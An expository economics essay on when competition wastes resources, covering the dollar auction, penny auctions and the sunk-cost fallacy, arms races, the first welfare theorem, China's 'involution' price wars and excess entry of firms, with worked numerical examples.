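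O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, traps only bidders who are in some way irrational. His conclusion depends on his assumptions. Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, report that later theorists found escalation again when they let bidders randomize or made them unsure of each other's strength. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) objects more broadly that results for auctions with a limit don't carry over to auctions without one, where continued bidding can be rational.

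Waniek and colleagues add spite to the dollar auction. If both players care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit, they keep bidding until one has bid their whole budget and the other is $1 short of it. With budgets of $2.50 each, they would pay a total of $4 for the dollar. If both are less spiteful, the auction usually ends after a single bid, as in O'Neill's solution.

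### The war of attrition

The dollar auction is closely related to the war of attrition, in which two rivals pay for every moment they stay in and the last to quit wins. An example is two firms losing money in a market that can support only one. Both rivals stop paying when the loser quits, so in effect the winner pays the loser's bid. Amann and Leininger (1996) therefore treat the war of attrition as the second-price version of the all-pay auction.

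Suppose the prize is 100 and staying in costs each side 1 a day. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side quits with a probability of about 1 percent a day. The other side is then indifferent between staying and quitting, since another day costs 1 and brings a 1 percent chance of winning 100. On average, the contest lasts 50 days and the two sides together spend 100, the full value of the prize. But the contest has a 37 percent chance of lasting more than 50 days and a 14 percent chance of lasting more than 100, when even the winner has spent more than the prize.

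The daily chance of quitting never changes, because the decision on day 90 is the same as the decision on day 1. If people become less likely to quit as their losses mount, something else must be influencing them. Researchers can use this to look for the sunk-cost fallacy.

### What bidders actually do

Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon" in his dollar auction (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011). He also advised holding the auction at a party, when spirits are high. His evidence is anecdotal, describes a setting that favours escalation, and doesn't include a count of the auctions that failed to escalate.

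The psychologist Allan Teger ran the game many times in laboratories and classrooms for his book *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980). Costanza's review reports that undergraduates, graduate students and faculty all bid in much the same way, and that some experts on game theory bid more than a dollar. People started bidding to make money, but as the bids approached $1, they wanted instead to save face, recover what they had put in or punish the other bidder, whom they blamed for their predicament. Each tended to think the other was crazy to continue, without seeing that they were both in the same position.

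In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike auctioned 10 Swiss francs to groups of four, after checking that everyone understood the rules.

| Seven groups of each | Highest bid (mean) | Second bid (mean) | Both, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first auction | 14.64 | 13.89 | 285% |
| Students, second auction | 5.39 | 4.32 | 97% |
| Executives, first auction | 15.32 | 14.96 | 303% |
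| Executives, second auction | 8.14 | 6.57 | 147% |

In six of the seven student groups, the first auction went above 10 francs. Ødegaard and Zheng's equilibrium predicts this in about one group in seven, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. One costly round brought the students' spending down to roughly the value of the prize. Asking people to set themselves a limit beforehand didn't help, as 39 percent broke it, but showing people what earlier groups had lost did.

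Escalation was weaker in a larger online experiment, where people bid for 50 cents against a computer programmed to keep raising until the bidding reached $1.10. Among the 195 people who played without preparation, the average highest bid was 42 cents, and only 26 percent bid more than the prize was worth. How much people escalate depends on the setting, and seven groups are too few for a reliable average.

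#### Penny auctions

Commercial penny auction sites provide much larger samples. Each bid in a penny auction costs a fixed fee, which the site keeps. The bid makes the bidder the leader and adds a little time to a countdown. When the clock runs out, the leader buys the item at a price that has risen slightly with each bid. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2015) covers about 166,000 auctions that Swoopo, then the largest such site, held between 2005 and 2009. A bid on Swoopo cost 75 cents in the United States.

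In equilibrium, every bid should break even and the site's revenue should average no more than the item's value. Swoopo took in about 150 percent of it, valuing items at Amazon's price where there was one. In the 2,187 auctions for cash, where the value is not in doubt, it took in 204 percent. It still lost money on slightly more than half of all its auctions. (As in Munger's classroom, most of what the bidders lost was only a transfer.)

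Augenblick found that in most auctions, bidders behaved close to equilibrium at first and moved further from it as the fees added up. Late in long auctions, people were paying 75 cents for a bid with an expected value of 18 to 24 cents. Simply enjoying winning or liking to gamble doesn't explain this pattern, because it should lead people to overbid by a similar amount throughout an auction.

He also followed individual users across auctions. The more a user had already spent in an auction, the less likely they were to leave. A given percentage rise in a user's own sunk costs had between 50 and 95 percent of the effect of the same percentage rise in the item's value. For the most experienced users, sunk costs had almost no effect.

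Sunk costs don't explain all the overspending. In auctions where the price rose by one cent per bid, people overbid from the beginning, before they had much to recover. Augenblick's own estimates suggest that the joy of winning and a taste for risk also play some role, and another team found that risk-seeking combined with differing valuations could account for when the auctions ended. No one assigned the sunk costs at random, so a user who has spent a lot on one camera may want it more than the last one they bid on. Comparing the same person across auctions only partly deals with this.

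### When the trailing side gives up

In a dollar auction between two people, whoever is behind can always retake the lead for another 10 cents. In many other contests, a side that falls behind has to win several times to catch up, and may decide it isn't worth trying.

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies rivals who fight a series of battles for one final prize. Suppose the contest is best-of-three for a prize of 100, and each battle works like Tullock's raffle. If each side wins one battle, the last is an ordinary raffle for 100, in which each side spends 25 and expects to net 25.

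One battle earlier, one side leads by one win to nil. If the leader wins this battle, it gets 100. If it loses, it faces a deciding battle worth 25 to each side, so it has 75 at stake. The trailing side has only 25 at stake, because it reaches the deciding battle if it wins and gets nothing if it loses. The leader spends about 14 and the trailing side about 5, which gives the leader a 75 percent chance of winning the contest in this battle. The trailing side can now expect to net less than 2, even though the two sides began as equals.

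Over the whole contest, the two sides spend 64 on average. That is more than the 50 they would spend on a single battle, since there are more battles to fight, but well short of the prize. Deng and colleagues prove that average spending stays below the prize no matter how many battles are added. The same is true of a tug-of-war, where a side must get a set number of wins ahead, however large that number is.

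They trace this to what they call exchangeability: only the number of wins matters, not their order. An early win then counts as much as a late one, so a lucky start becomes a lasting advantage. If the prize instead goes to the first side to win a set number of battles in a row, one defeat wipes out the leader's progress. The trailing side therefore always has a reason to keep fighting, and total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the required streak gets longer.

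In Deng and colleagues' model, the general condition for rivals to spend almost the whole prize is that whoever is ahead will almost certainly fall behind at some point before the end. Outside shocks can cause this. In one version of the model, changes in the environment keep reopening the competition between an incumbent and a challenger, and the two eventually spend almost the whole prize. Deng and colleagues suggest Nokia and Kodak as examples of leaders that lost their advantage when the technology changed, but don't measure what anyone spent.

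Discouragement therefore limits spending only where leads are hard to overturn. Even when competition in this model is most intense, rivals together spend no more on average than the prize is worth. A race that escalates beyond that must have another cause, such as mistakes, spite or a prize whose value grows as the race goes on.

### Do states race like this?

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, comparing the military budgets of France and Russia with those of Germany and Austria-Hungary. The yearly increase in their combined spending rose almost linearly with the total, as the equations predict for a runaway race. But he had only four data points, so the close fit is weak evidence for his theory.

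Economists have since fitted versions of the equations to many pairs of states, with mixed results. They have most often found each side reacting to the other when studying India and Pakistan. Greece and Turkey also have a long-running dispute, but studies of them disagree, and many find no clear reaction. During the Cold War, a superpower's own previous budget often predicted its next one better than its rival's spending did.

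These tests cannot easily distinguish a reaction to a rival from a response to a shared cause. Two neighbours may both spend more because both economies are growing, or because a third country has started a war. Budgets are also a poor measure of what alarms a rival, which may be a new missile or a secret programme. And a government can respond to what it expects the other side to do next year, so its response appears in the data before the other side's move.

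Recent totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated world military spending at $2,718 billion in 2024, 9.4 percent more in real terms than the year before. That rise could reflect governments reacting to one another or many governments reacting separately to the war in Ukraine.

Costanza applied the dollar auction to the nuclear arms race and judged that the cost of the bidding was "no doubt" well above the value of the prize. He estimated neither, and he acknowledged that nobody knows exactly what the prize is in the arms race. He also drew on Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's study of international conflicts, which found that leaders start serious disputes only when they expect to gain. In one of its cases, Prussia entered a dispute with Switzerland over Neuchâtel in 1856, discovered that it had underestimated French and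 British support for the Swiss, and backed down, which bidders in the dollar auction find very hard to do.

### Arms that change the outcome

Calling an arms race wasteful assumes that the two sides' weapons cancel out, and they may not. If one state disarms and its neighbour then invades, the weapons it gave up were worth something. Successful deterrence is hard to see because the result is a war that doesn't happen. Two states that arm for thirty years and never fight may have wasted their money or kept the peace with it, and their budgets would look the same either way.

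The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races have left states worse off by wasting resources, souring relations and making war more likely. But he identifies conditions in which a state that only wants security is right to race, such as when attacking is easier than defending, which makes falling behind especially dangerous. The same is true when the state is declining and faces a rising adversary, or when new technology has made its existing advantage obsolete. Britain was in roughly this last position after 1906, when its new battleship *Dreadnought* outclassed all the older ships in which it had a large lead over Germany. This reopened a contest that Britain had been winning, as a shock does in Deng and colleagues' model.

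A country can also escalate an arms race to win by exhausting its rival. Waniek and colleagues cite the widespread belief that the American build-up under Ronald Reagan was meant to strain the Soviet economy until it could no longer compete. If so, raising the rival's expenses was part of the purpose, as it is for a spiteful bidder. Historians dispute how much the build-up contributed to the Soviet collapse. Even if it was decisive, the race could still have been negative-sum for the two rivals, whatever it was worth to everyone else.

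If both sides cut their forces in the same proportion, say by half, deterrence between them might be just as strong, and the other half would then have been wasted. But this need not hold if a third power is also arming, or if the smaller forces would be easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races make war more likely, so the benefits of arming are even less certain than the cost.

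## Under what conditions do competing sellers still use resources well?

A price cut transfers money to buyers without using up resources, so price competition can leave sellers poorer and society as a whole richer. This can happen even in a price war, where a firm can look much like a bidder in the dollar auction, losing money every month and staying in because it hopes its rival will quit first. The first welfare theorem in economics gives conditions under which buyers and sellers use resources so well that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

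### The first welfare theorem

The theorem concerns a market economy in equilibrium, where prices have adjusted until buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. It says that no Pareto improvement remains, as long as four conditions hold:

- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because each is too small to change them.
- There is a market for everything that matters to people, including goods for later delivery and insurance against any event.
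- There are no real externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on others directly and not through prices.
- People's wants are never fully satisfied, so a little more money could always buy something that makes a person better off.

To prove this, suppose an economy consists of Ann, who has an income of 100, and Ben, who has 60, including their shares of firms' profits. Somebody proposes a different allocation that Ann prefers and Ben likes exactly as much as what he has now. At market prices, Ann's new bundle of goods must cost more than 100, because otherwise she would have bought it already. Ben's must cost at least 60, because if it cost 55, for example, he could have bought it and spent the other 5 on something extra. The proposed allocation therefore costs more than 160 in total. But firms already choose the most profitable plans at those prices, and all the money they take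 in ends up as somebody's income, so the economy can't produce goods worth more than 160, and the proposed allocation is impossible.

The argument fails if any one of these conditions is not met. A firm that can move prices may profit by producing less, and then 160 is no longer the most the economy could produce. If nobody sells clean air, Ann could get more of it without spending more than 100. And if Ben already had everything he wanted, he might be just as happy with a bundle that costs 55, which would free 5 for Ann.

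Markets can disappear when one side knows more than the other. A buyer who can't tell a sound used car from a faulty one won't pay extra just because the seller says the car is sound, so there is no separate market for sound cars.

An efficient outcome can still be very unfair, since the theorem holds even if Ann owns almost everything. The theorem also describes a market already in equilibrium. It doesn't show that a market reaches equilibrium quickly, and it leaves out the harm from bankruptcies before it does.

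Some common examples of wasteful competition fall outside the theorem. In an essay for Econlib, James Broughel calls it a misconception that competitive markets yield efficient outcomes, and describes two executives who exhaust themselves competing for one top job. The executives are rivals for a fixed prize, not price-taking sellers. Broughel's worry about firms that crowd into a market and copy one another is more relevant. He accepts Friedrich Hayek's point that competition reveals which products and methods work, but suggests that a variety of experiments might reveal this just as well. The theorem can't settle whether he is right, because it takes the available products and methods as given.

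### Losing customers to a cheaper rival

A bakery sells 100 loaves a day at 5 each. Flour and labour cost it 3 a loaf, so it makes a profit of 200 a day. A rival with the same costs opens next door and charges 4. All 100 customers switch, and 20 people who would not pay 5 now buy a loaf as well. They value a loaf at 4.50 on average.

| | Change per day |
|---|---|
| Old bakery | −200 |
| Its 100 former customers | +100 |
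| 20 new customers | +10 |
| New bakery | +120 |
| Total | +30 |

The old bakery has lost its entire 200, half to its former customers and half to the new bakery. The net gain of 30 comes entirely from the 20 extra loaves, which cost 3 each to make and are worth 4.50. If the new bakery could make a loaf for 2, the total gain would be 150, because it would also save flour and labour worth 100 on the loaves people were already buying.

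Prices can also fall too far. Suppose a loaf costs 3 to make, and a price war cuts its price from 3 to 2, raising sales from 140 to 160 a day. The sellers now lose 160 a day, but the buyers gain 150 of that. The remaining 10 is waste, because the 20 extra loaves cost 3 each to make and are worth only 2.50 on average to buyers. The sellers' losses here are sixteen times the waste, so financial losses in an industry are a poor measure of how badly it uses resources.

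The old bakery's loss is a pecuniary externality because it works only through prices. If smoke from the new bakery's chimney dirtied a neighbour's washing, that would be a real externality because it would harm the neighbour directly. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain why economists traditionally ignored pecuniary externalities when judging efficiency. When a price changes, one side of a sale gains what the other side loses. People also buy and sell slightly different amounts after the change, but a small adjustment leaves them almost no worse off if they had already chosen the best amount.

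### When price effects do not cancel out

Greenwald and Stiglitz then show that this reasoning fails when markets are missing or some people know more than others, which they say is true of practically all economies. They imagine a government that introduces a small tax t and pays everyone just enough compensation to leave them as well off as before. If money is left over, the government could have made everyone better off. Starting from no taxes, the leftover money R changes at the rate

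dR/dt = Π − B

Π is how much the tax raises firms' profits by changing conditions they can't control, such as the average quality of goods on the market. B is how much those changes raise what households must spend to stay as well off. Neither term includes the direct effect of prices, which has cancelled out. When the theorem's conditions hold, both terms are zero and the tax brings no benefit. When buyers can't see quality, a price change can alter which goods people offer for sale, and therefore the average quality. Π and B would then cancel only by coincidence, so some small tax or subsidy could make everyone better off.

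For example, suppose 50 people own sound used cars and 50 own faulty ones. A sound car is worth 10,000 to a buyer and 8,000 to its owner, and a faulty one is worth 4,000 to a buyer and 2,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most 7,000, the average value. At that price the owners of sound cars keep them, so only faulty cars sell, for at most 4,000. Each sale of a sound car would have created a gain of 2,000, so the total loss from the 50 missed sales is 100,000.

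A subsidy slightly above 1,000 a car would bring the sound cars back to the market. More generally, Greenwald and Stiglitz find that any small tax or subsidy that raises average quality is beneficial. There is no loss to the owners of the better cars to subtract from this benefit, because an owner who is only just willing to sell is no worse off for selling.

A missing insurance market can have a similar effect, as the title of Lee and Zeckhauser's *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (1982) indicates. (A contingent claim is a contract that pays out in a specified event.) For example, grain farmers who can't insure against a bad harvest still recover part of their loss when scarcity raises the price of grain. If merchants start bringing in grain in bad years, the price stays low. Buyers save exactly what the farmers lose on the local grain, but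 the farmers lose it when they are poorest, so the loss may hurt them more than the saving helps the buyers.

These results show that a helpful intervention exists, but not that a particular government will find it. Greenwald and Stiglitz note that they leave out the political process, and they assume that the government can compensate everyone who loses. Anyone who wants to restrict price competition still has to say which condition has failed and why the restriction would help.

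### Which condition each race breaks

| Race | What goes wrong | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| For a fixed prize, such as an import licence | One firm's effort directly lowers the others' chances, and officials award the prize for effort instead of selling it | No real externalities; a market for everything |
| For rank | One person's purchase makes other people's possessions compare badly | No real externalities |
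| Between sellers of hidden quality | Buyers can't pay more for what they can't see | A market for everything |
| For an unowned resource, such as fish in the open sea | Nobody charges for the fish, and each catch leaves fewer for other boats | No real externalities; a market for everything |
| Between firms with high fixed costs and market power | A newcomer duplicates costs to win sales that were already profitable for someone else | Price-taking |

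The bottom row applies to the bakeries too. If the new bakery had to rent an oven for 80 a day, it would still earn 40, but the total gain of 30 would become a loss of 50.

An industry can belong in several rows. Drug companies have high fixed costs, sell products whose quality patients can't judge, and lobby for favourable rules. A drug company's price cut may be an ordinary transfer to patients even if its lobbying is pure waste, so we need to assess each form of competition separately.

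### What China calls involution

China's recent price wars test these distinctions on a large scale. Chinese officials call them "involution" (*neijuan*, literally "rolling inward"). In 1963, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the English word to describe how Javanese farmers worked the same rice fields ever more intensively. The historians Philip Huang and Prasenjit Duara later brought the term into the study of China, Huang to describe family farms and Duara to describe rural tax collection. Around 2020, Chinese students and office workers adopted it for exhausting competition in which nobody gets ahead.

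In industry, "involution" covers several problems. RAND's *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (2025) lists underused capacity, severe price wars, squeezed margins and persistent deflation, and describes the government's campaign against involution as a repeat of earlier campaigns against excess investment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise sees involution as a concentrated form of an old problem, in which China's production grows faster than its domestic demand.

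China's leadership called for action against "involution-style" competition at its annual economic conference in December 2024. On 1 July 2025, according to the South China Morning Post, a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping called for better products and the "orderly exit of outdated production capacity". Earlier campaigns set quotas for cutting capacity and shut old plants. Caixin Global's *China's New Cure for Price Wars* (2025) explains that private firms now own most of the excess capacity, and that policymakers prefer to ban below-cost sales, discourage buyers from always taking the lowest bid, and support mergers.

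#### Transfers and waste in the price wars

| Effect | Transfer or waste? |
|---|---|
| Lower prices | Mostly a transfer from sellers to buyers |
| Late payment of suppliers | Mostly a transfer from suppliers to their customers |
| Factories that stand idle | Waste of the materials and labour that built them |
| Subsidies for new plants | The subsidy is a transfer, but an unneeded plant is waste |
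| Worse or unsafe products | Waste if buyers didn't know what they were getting |

Late payment is a serious complaint, but it mainly transfers money from suppliers to buyers. Caixin Global's *China Intensifies War on Toxic Competition as Economy Suffers* (2025) reports that some suppliers to carmakers waited more than 240 days to be paid. At 5 percent interest, a 240-day delay costs a supplier about 3.3 percent of the bill, and the carmaker gains the same amount. The delay wastes resources if good suppliers go bankrupt while they wait.

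Subsidised entry is a clearer case of waste. Caixin Global reports that local governments used indiscriminate subsidies to attract investment in fashionable industries, which led to redundant projects. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and its output will be worth 70 after running costs. No firm would build it unaided, but with a subsidy of 40 the investor makes 10. Taxpayers lose 40, so the country is 30 worse off. If the plant takes some of its sales from existing plants, the country loses more. The local government may still count the plant as a success, because the jobs are local and the plants that lose business are elsewhere.

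The solar industry probably has waste of this kind. Sorensen's *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* reports that China is on track to make five to eight times as many panels as its projected domestic demand, and that many solar companies are going bust. China exports many of its panels and the buyers benefit from the low prices, so that ratio doesn't measure waste. The discounts to foreign buyers are a transfer for the world as a whole, but a loss to China if only Chinese gains count.

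#### Cheap goods and bad goods

The official case against price wars relies mainly on quality. In Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026), an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, warns that irrational competition may allow "bad money to drive out good". As in the used-car problem, if buyers see the price but not the quality, a firm can win customers by using thinner material, and honest firms must do the same or lose sales.

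Many of the enforcement cases fit that description. The state news site 中国网 reports in *如何整治“内卷式”竞争* (2026) that authorities had handled 29,000 cases of substandard goods at low prices by the end of August 2026, in a drive that began that year. A later selection in 央广网's *市场监管总局公布5起打击劣质低价典型案例* (2026) includes three dealers who bought 7,090 sheets of fire-resistant plywood at an average of 23 yuan each, when sheets that met the standard usually cost 30 to 50 yuan. Samples failed the fire tests, and the dealers lost 259,000 yuan in fines and confiscations. In the other cases, inspectors found faulty fireworks, diesel that failed a safety test, a package tour that did not match its advertising, and cables from a maker that could not show a production licence.

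None of these five cases depends on a low price being illegal in itself. The plywood, for example, would have been just as dangerous at 40 yuan. The five are only a sample that the regulator chose, but the 29,000 total also includes substandard goods, so it doesn't measure how many firms sold sound products below cost.

Hidden quality could still be a problem in ordinary price wars. A solar panel should last for decades, but a buyer can't easily check whether it will. Standards, inspections and long warranties address this problem more directly than a minimum price does, since a firm that must charge more can still use cheaper materials.

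#### What counts as below cost?

Chinese law already banned dumping at low prices, but gave little guidance on how to calculate a firm's costs. In September 2026, the planning agency and the market regulator issued a notice to fill the gap. Xinhua reports that officials should use the firm's own production cost where they can, and otherwise the industry average, allowing some margin below it. Yu (2026) reports in *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* that officials may adjust the figures for firms that use much less of their capacity than the industry average. The notice doesn't name the industries it will apply to.

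That adjustment matters because the cost of a unit depends on how many units a factory makes. If a factory has monthly overheads of 100 and spends 1 per unit on materials and labour, each unit costs 2 when it makes 100 units. If orders fall to 50, each costs 3, although the factory is no less efficient. At a market price of 2, the factory takes in 100 from those 50 units, pays 50 for materials and labour, and has 50 left towards its overheads. It loses 50 a month, but if it closed it would lose the full 100 a month until it could shed those overheads.

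Selling below full cost can be the best use of a factory that already exists. If the low price lasts, though, some factories should close or switch to other products, and losses push their owners to make that change. Local government support can prevent this and keep the excess capacity in place for years.

Trivium China's *Regulators to probe underpricing* (2025) criticised an earlier version of the policy, arguing that regulators could hardly assign long-term research costs to individual products and that a mistake could force a firm into unprofitable pricing. It added that focusing on prices risked overlooking the mismatch between supply and demand.

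#### Too much supply or too few customers?

Li argues in *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem* that weak domestic demand is a deeper problem than overcapacity. If that is right, many of the idle factories would be busy with more household spending, so building them was not a mistake. In that case, a minimum price would make things worse by giving people another reason not to buy.

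Other economists put more weight on supply. In The East is Read's *Huang Yiping*, the economist describes both persistent excess supply and a marked shortfall in demand, and the headline blames misused industrial policy. We can't tell from prices alone which matters more, because they fall in either case. We can learn more by asking whether an industry would still have too many factories if household spending recovered. Solar panel output is several times domestic demand, so a normal recovery in Chinese spending would fall far short of closing the gap. Weak demand more plausibly explains excess capacity in products that households buy directly, such as cars, although Caixin Global found that investment in car production kept rising even when factories had spare capacity.

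Factory prices rose by 0.4 percent in August 2026 after falling by 0.7 percent in July. Xinhua reports that the statistics bureau attributed the rise partly to stronger demand from industrial upgrading. The rise covers only one month and came before the September notice, so we can't tell from it whether the cost rules work.

#### Who gains from a price floor?

A price floor can protect established firms from the competitors who would serve buyers best. The notice reduces this danger by starting from each firm's own costs, so an efficient firm can still undercut the others. The risk is greater when a firm's records don't allow a reliable calculation and officials use the industry average cost instead. If that average is 10 and officials allow a margin of 10 percent, the minimum price is 9, so a newcomer without reliable records that can make the product for 8 could not sell it for 8.50. Trivium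 China notes that the 2025 policy had industry associations survey average costs, and their established members have an obvious interest in a high figure.

Firms may also agree to limit output. Caixin Global's *Tackling Involution* (2025) reports that leading makers of solar glass planned a joint 30 percent cut in production starting in July 2025, and that the solar association was guiding firms to sign a voluntary pact on output. Such cuts could save resources if firms had been making glass worth less than the materials and energy used to make it. But they can equally work as a cartel. If the bakers in the earlier example agreed to raise their price from 3 to 5, sales would fall from 140 loaves to 100. The bakers would gain 200 a day and the buyers would lose 240.

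Not every restriction on pricing favours sellers in this way. According to ChinaTechNews' *China Moves to End Destructive Online Price Wars* (2026), seven agencies barred online platforms in October 2026 from demanding that merchants give them the lowest price anywhere online. Under such a demand, a merchant who offers a discount on a rival site must match it on the first platform, which makes discounts more expensive. Ending the practice could lower some prices. The order also bans algorithms that automatically undercut competitors, and that ban is more likely to raise prices.

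Price floors are also hard to enforce while factories stand idle. In July 2026, the solar association published a standard method for calculating costs. In *new PV cost standard gives price enforcement a yardstick* (2026), PolicyCN doubts whether an auditable benchmark can change what firms do while excess capacity keeps pushing prices down. A firm with spare capacity gains from any sale that more than covers materials and labour, so it has a reason to get around the floor with rebates, free extras or easier credit.

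## When do firms mainly take customers from one another?

In the bakery example, the newcomer that had to rent an oven made a profit, even though its arrival left people worse off overall. It sold 120 loaves a day, 100 of which its neighbour would otherwise have sold. Economists call sales taken from rivals "business stealing", though they are legal.

### The second repair shop

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Most successful entrepreneurship is unproductive*, makes this argument with a story about two mechanics. Fred opens the only car repair shop in a town, which saves people from driving broken cars or replacing them. Tom then opens an identical shop about a mile closer to the centre. Drivers go to the nearest shop, so Tom gets most of Fred's customers. Tom's shop does useful work, but Fred was already doing nearly all of it. If the shop cost more to build than the shorter journeys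 are worth, the town is poorer, even though Tom earns a good living.

One reader of the post supposes that Fred's and Tom's shops each cost $1 million. Fred's would pay for itself in ten years if it benefits the town by $100,000 a year, while Tom's would take a hundred years if it adds only $10,000 a year.

According to the post, most new businesses resemble Tom's, because slightly improving on a rival's offer is easier than creating something new. In one of its examples, a city's eleventh sushi chain enlarges the market by 2 percent but takes 15 percent of the other restaurants' customers. The post names Google, Airbnb and Nvidia as exceptions. Its examples are invented or hand-picked, so they show that a firm can succeed mainly by taking rivals' customers, but not that most do.

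The story also leaves out prices. If Tom's arrival makes both shops charge less, people who had put off repairs will pay for them. These additional repairs are a gain, like the extra loaves in the bakery example. One reader expects this gain to outweigh the duplicated fixed costs in most markets.

Convenience matters too, and it limits how much of Fred's trade Tom can take. A driver who saves four minutes by going to Tom's shop and values time at 50 cents a minute will pay at most $2 extra to go there. Fred can keep that driver by charging a little over $2 less than Tom, and can keep less hurried drivers with a smaller discount. Tom then mostly serves the people who benefit most from his location. If Fred closes, somebody else can use his building and employ his mechanics, so the waste is less than the full cost of a shop.

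Another reader imagines a law against entering a market with a slightly better service. Society would be much poorer after a few years, because small improvements add up. The reader concludes that a typical entrant like Tom is probably doing some good. The argument is convincing about the law's harm, but it doesn't show that the typical entrant does good, since a few very valuable entrants could account for most of the benefit. Still, nobody can reliably pick those entrants in advance, and the risk that someone like Tom will arrive gives Fred a reason to improve his shop now.

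### What one more firm is worth

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out when a market attracts too many firms. In their basic model, N identical firms sell the same product. Each pays a set-up cost K to enter and then sells q units at a price P. Making q units costs c(q), and making one more costs c′, the marginal cost. The total gain to buyers and firms is the value of everything sold minus the cost of making it and setting up the firms:

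W = ∫₀^(Nq) P(s) ds − N·c(q) − N·K

When another firm enters, it adds its own sales q, but the sales of each existing firm also change, by dq/dN. Differentiating W with respect to N gives

dW/dN = P·(q + N·dq/dN) − c(q) − N·c′·dq/dN − K

The terms Pq − c(q) − K are simply one firm's profit, so this simplifies to

dW/dN = profit + N·(P − c′)·(dq/dN)

The second term measures business stealing. It is negative if existing firms sell less after entry (dq/dN < 0) and each sale they lose was worth more than it cost to produce (P > c′). An entrant considers only the first term, its own profit, so firms keep entering after the total gain has started to fall.

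Suppose a product costs 20 a unit to make and each firm has a set-up cost of 100. Nobody would buy at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 below that sells one more unit. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, which economists call Cournot competition.

| Firms | Price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 1,500 | 800 | 2,300 |
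| 3 | 40 | 20 | 300 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 156 | 2,048 | 2,672 |
| 7 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 2,450 | 2,450 |

Buyers and firms together gain the most when there are three firms, but a fourth can still make a profit of 156 by entering. It sells 16 units, 12 of which the other three would have sold. The lower price does bring extra sales in this market, as the reader of the LessWrong post expected, but only 4. Buyers value those 4 units at 72 more than they cost to make. Since the set-up cost is 100, the fourth firm's entry leaves everyone together 28 worse off.

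The formula gives the same answer. With three firms, each firm makes a profit of 300, a sale is worth 20 more than it costs, and each firm's sales are falling by 5 for every firm added. The value of one more firm is therefore 300 + 3 × 20 × (−5), which is zero.

Entry continues until seven firms are just breaking even. For any market with a straight-line demand curve and a constant marginal cost, the number of firms that enter (Nₑ) and the best number (N*) are related by

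(Nₑ + 1)² = (N* + 1)³

If three firms are best, both sides equal 64 and seven firms enter. If eight are best, both sides equal 729 and 26 enter.

The losses are much smaller than one might expect from these numbers. In the example, buyers would gain 3,200 if the product sold at its marginal cost and there were no set-up costs. Having seven firms instead of three wastes 250, or 7.8 percent of that amount. The four extra firms cost 400 to set up, but they also lead to ten extra sales, which are worth 150 more to buyers than they cost to produce. When 26 firms enter instead of eight, the loss is only 3.8 percent. A market can support that many firms only if setting one up is cheap, so each unnecessary firm wastes little.

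Buyers also gain 650 from having seven firms rather than three, while the firms lose 900. Limiting entry because of this result would take money from customers and give it to established firms, unless the customers are compensated.

### When the bias disappears or reverses

If firms take the market price as given, they sell up to the point where another unit costs as much as it brings in. P − c′ is then zero, and so is the business-stealing term. A firm that loses a few sales to an entrant saves as much in costs as it loses in revenue, so the entrant's profit accurately measures what it adds. This is why the first welfare theorem, which assumes price-taking, holds despite business stealing.

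The opposite case is a cartel. Suppose the firms in the example agree to keep the price at 60, so total sales stay at 40 however many firms there are. Their combined margin is 1,600, enough to cover 16 set-up costs of 100. If anyone may join the cartel, 16 firms enter, each sells 2.5 units and none makes a profit. Buyers gain no more than they would from a single firm, so the other 15 set-up costs are wasted. Mankiw and Whinston compare this to Posner's argument about full dissipation.

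There can also be too few firms, though in the basic model never by more than one. Suppose two firms in the example would undercut each other until the price fell to 20. A second firm would add 700 to the total gain, but it would lose its set-up cost. Expecting this, it stays out, and the first firm keeps its monopoly.

Variety can reverse the bias. Suppose a vegetarian restaurant opens in a town that has only steakhouses. It charges 20 for a meal, although some of its customers would have paid 40. Those customers keep the difference, so the owner doesn't count it when deciding whether to open. Mankiw and Whinston add a third term for this benefit to the formula. It is positive when buyers value variety, and it works against the business-stealing term. In one widely used model of how much people value variety, the benefit always outweighs business stealing, and too few firms enter. But they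 also found other preferences for which business stealing always outweighs the benefit, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a particular industry has too many firms.

The basic model may also make entry look worse than it is because it assumes that all firms have the same costs and that products never improve. No entrant can therefore win customers by producing at lower cost. When a firm enters with a new product or method, its rivals' losses still count as business stealing, but races to invent also create knowledge that others can use.

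### Too many radio stations?

Commercial radio is a good industry for measuring business stealing. A station costs about the same to run whether 1,000 or 100,000 people are listening, so if it takes its listeners from other stations, almost all of its costs duplicate theirs.

Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, compared American cities with different numbers of radio stations. They used data on listening and advertising prices to estimate how much another station would increase the total audience and how much it would take from existing stations. They inferred stations' costs from how many stations each city had, assuming that the existing stations covered their costs and that one more would lose money.

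*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* estimates that free entry costs stations and advertisers an amount equal to 45 percent of the industry's revenue, compared with having the best number of stations. An earlier version, covering 135 metropolitan markets, put the loss at 40 percent.

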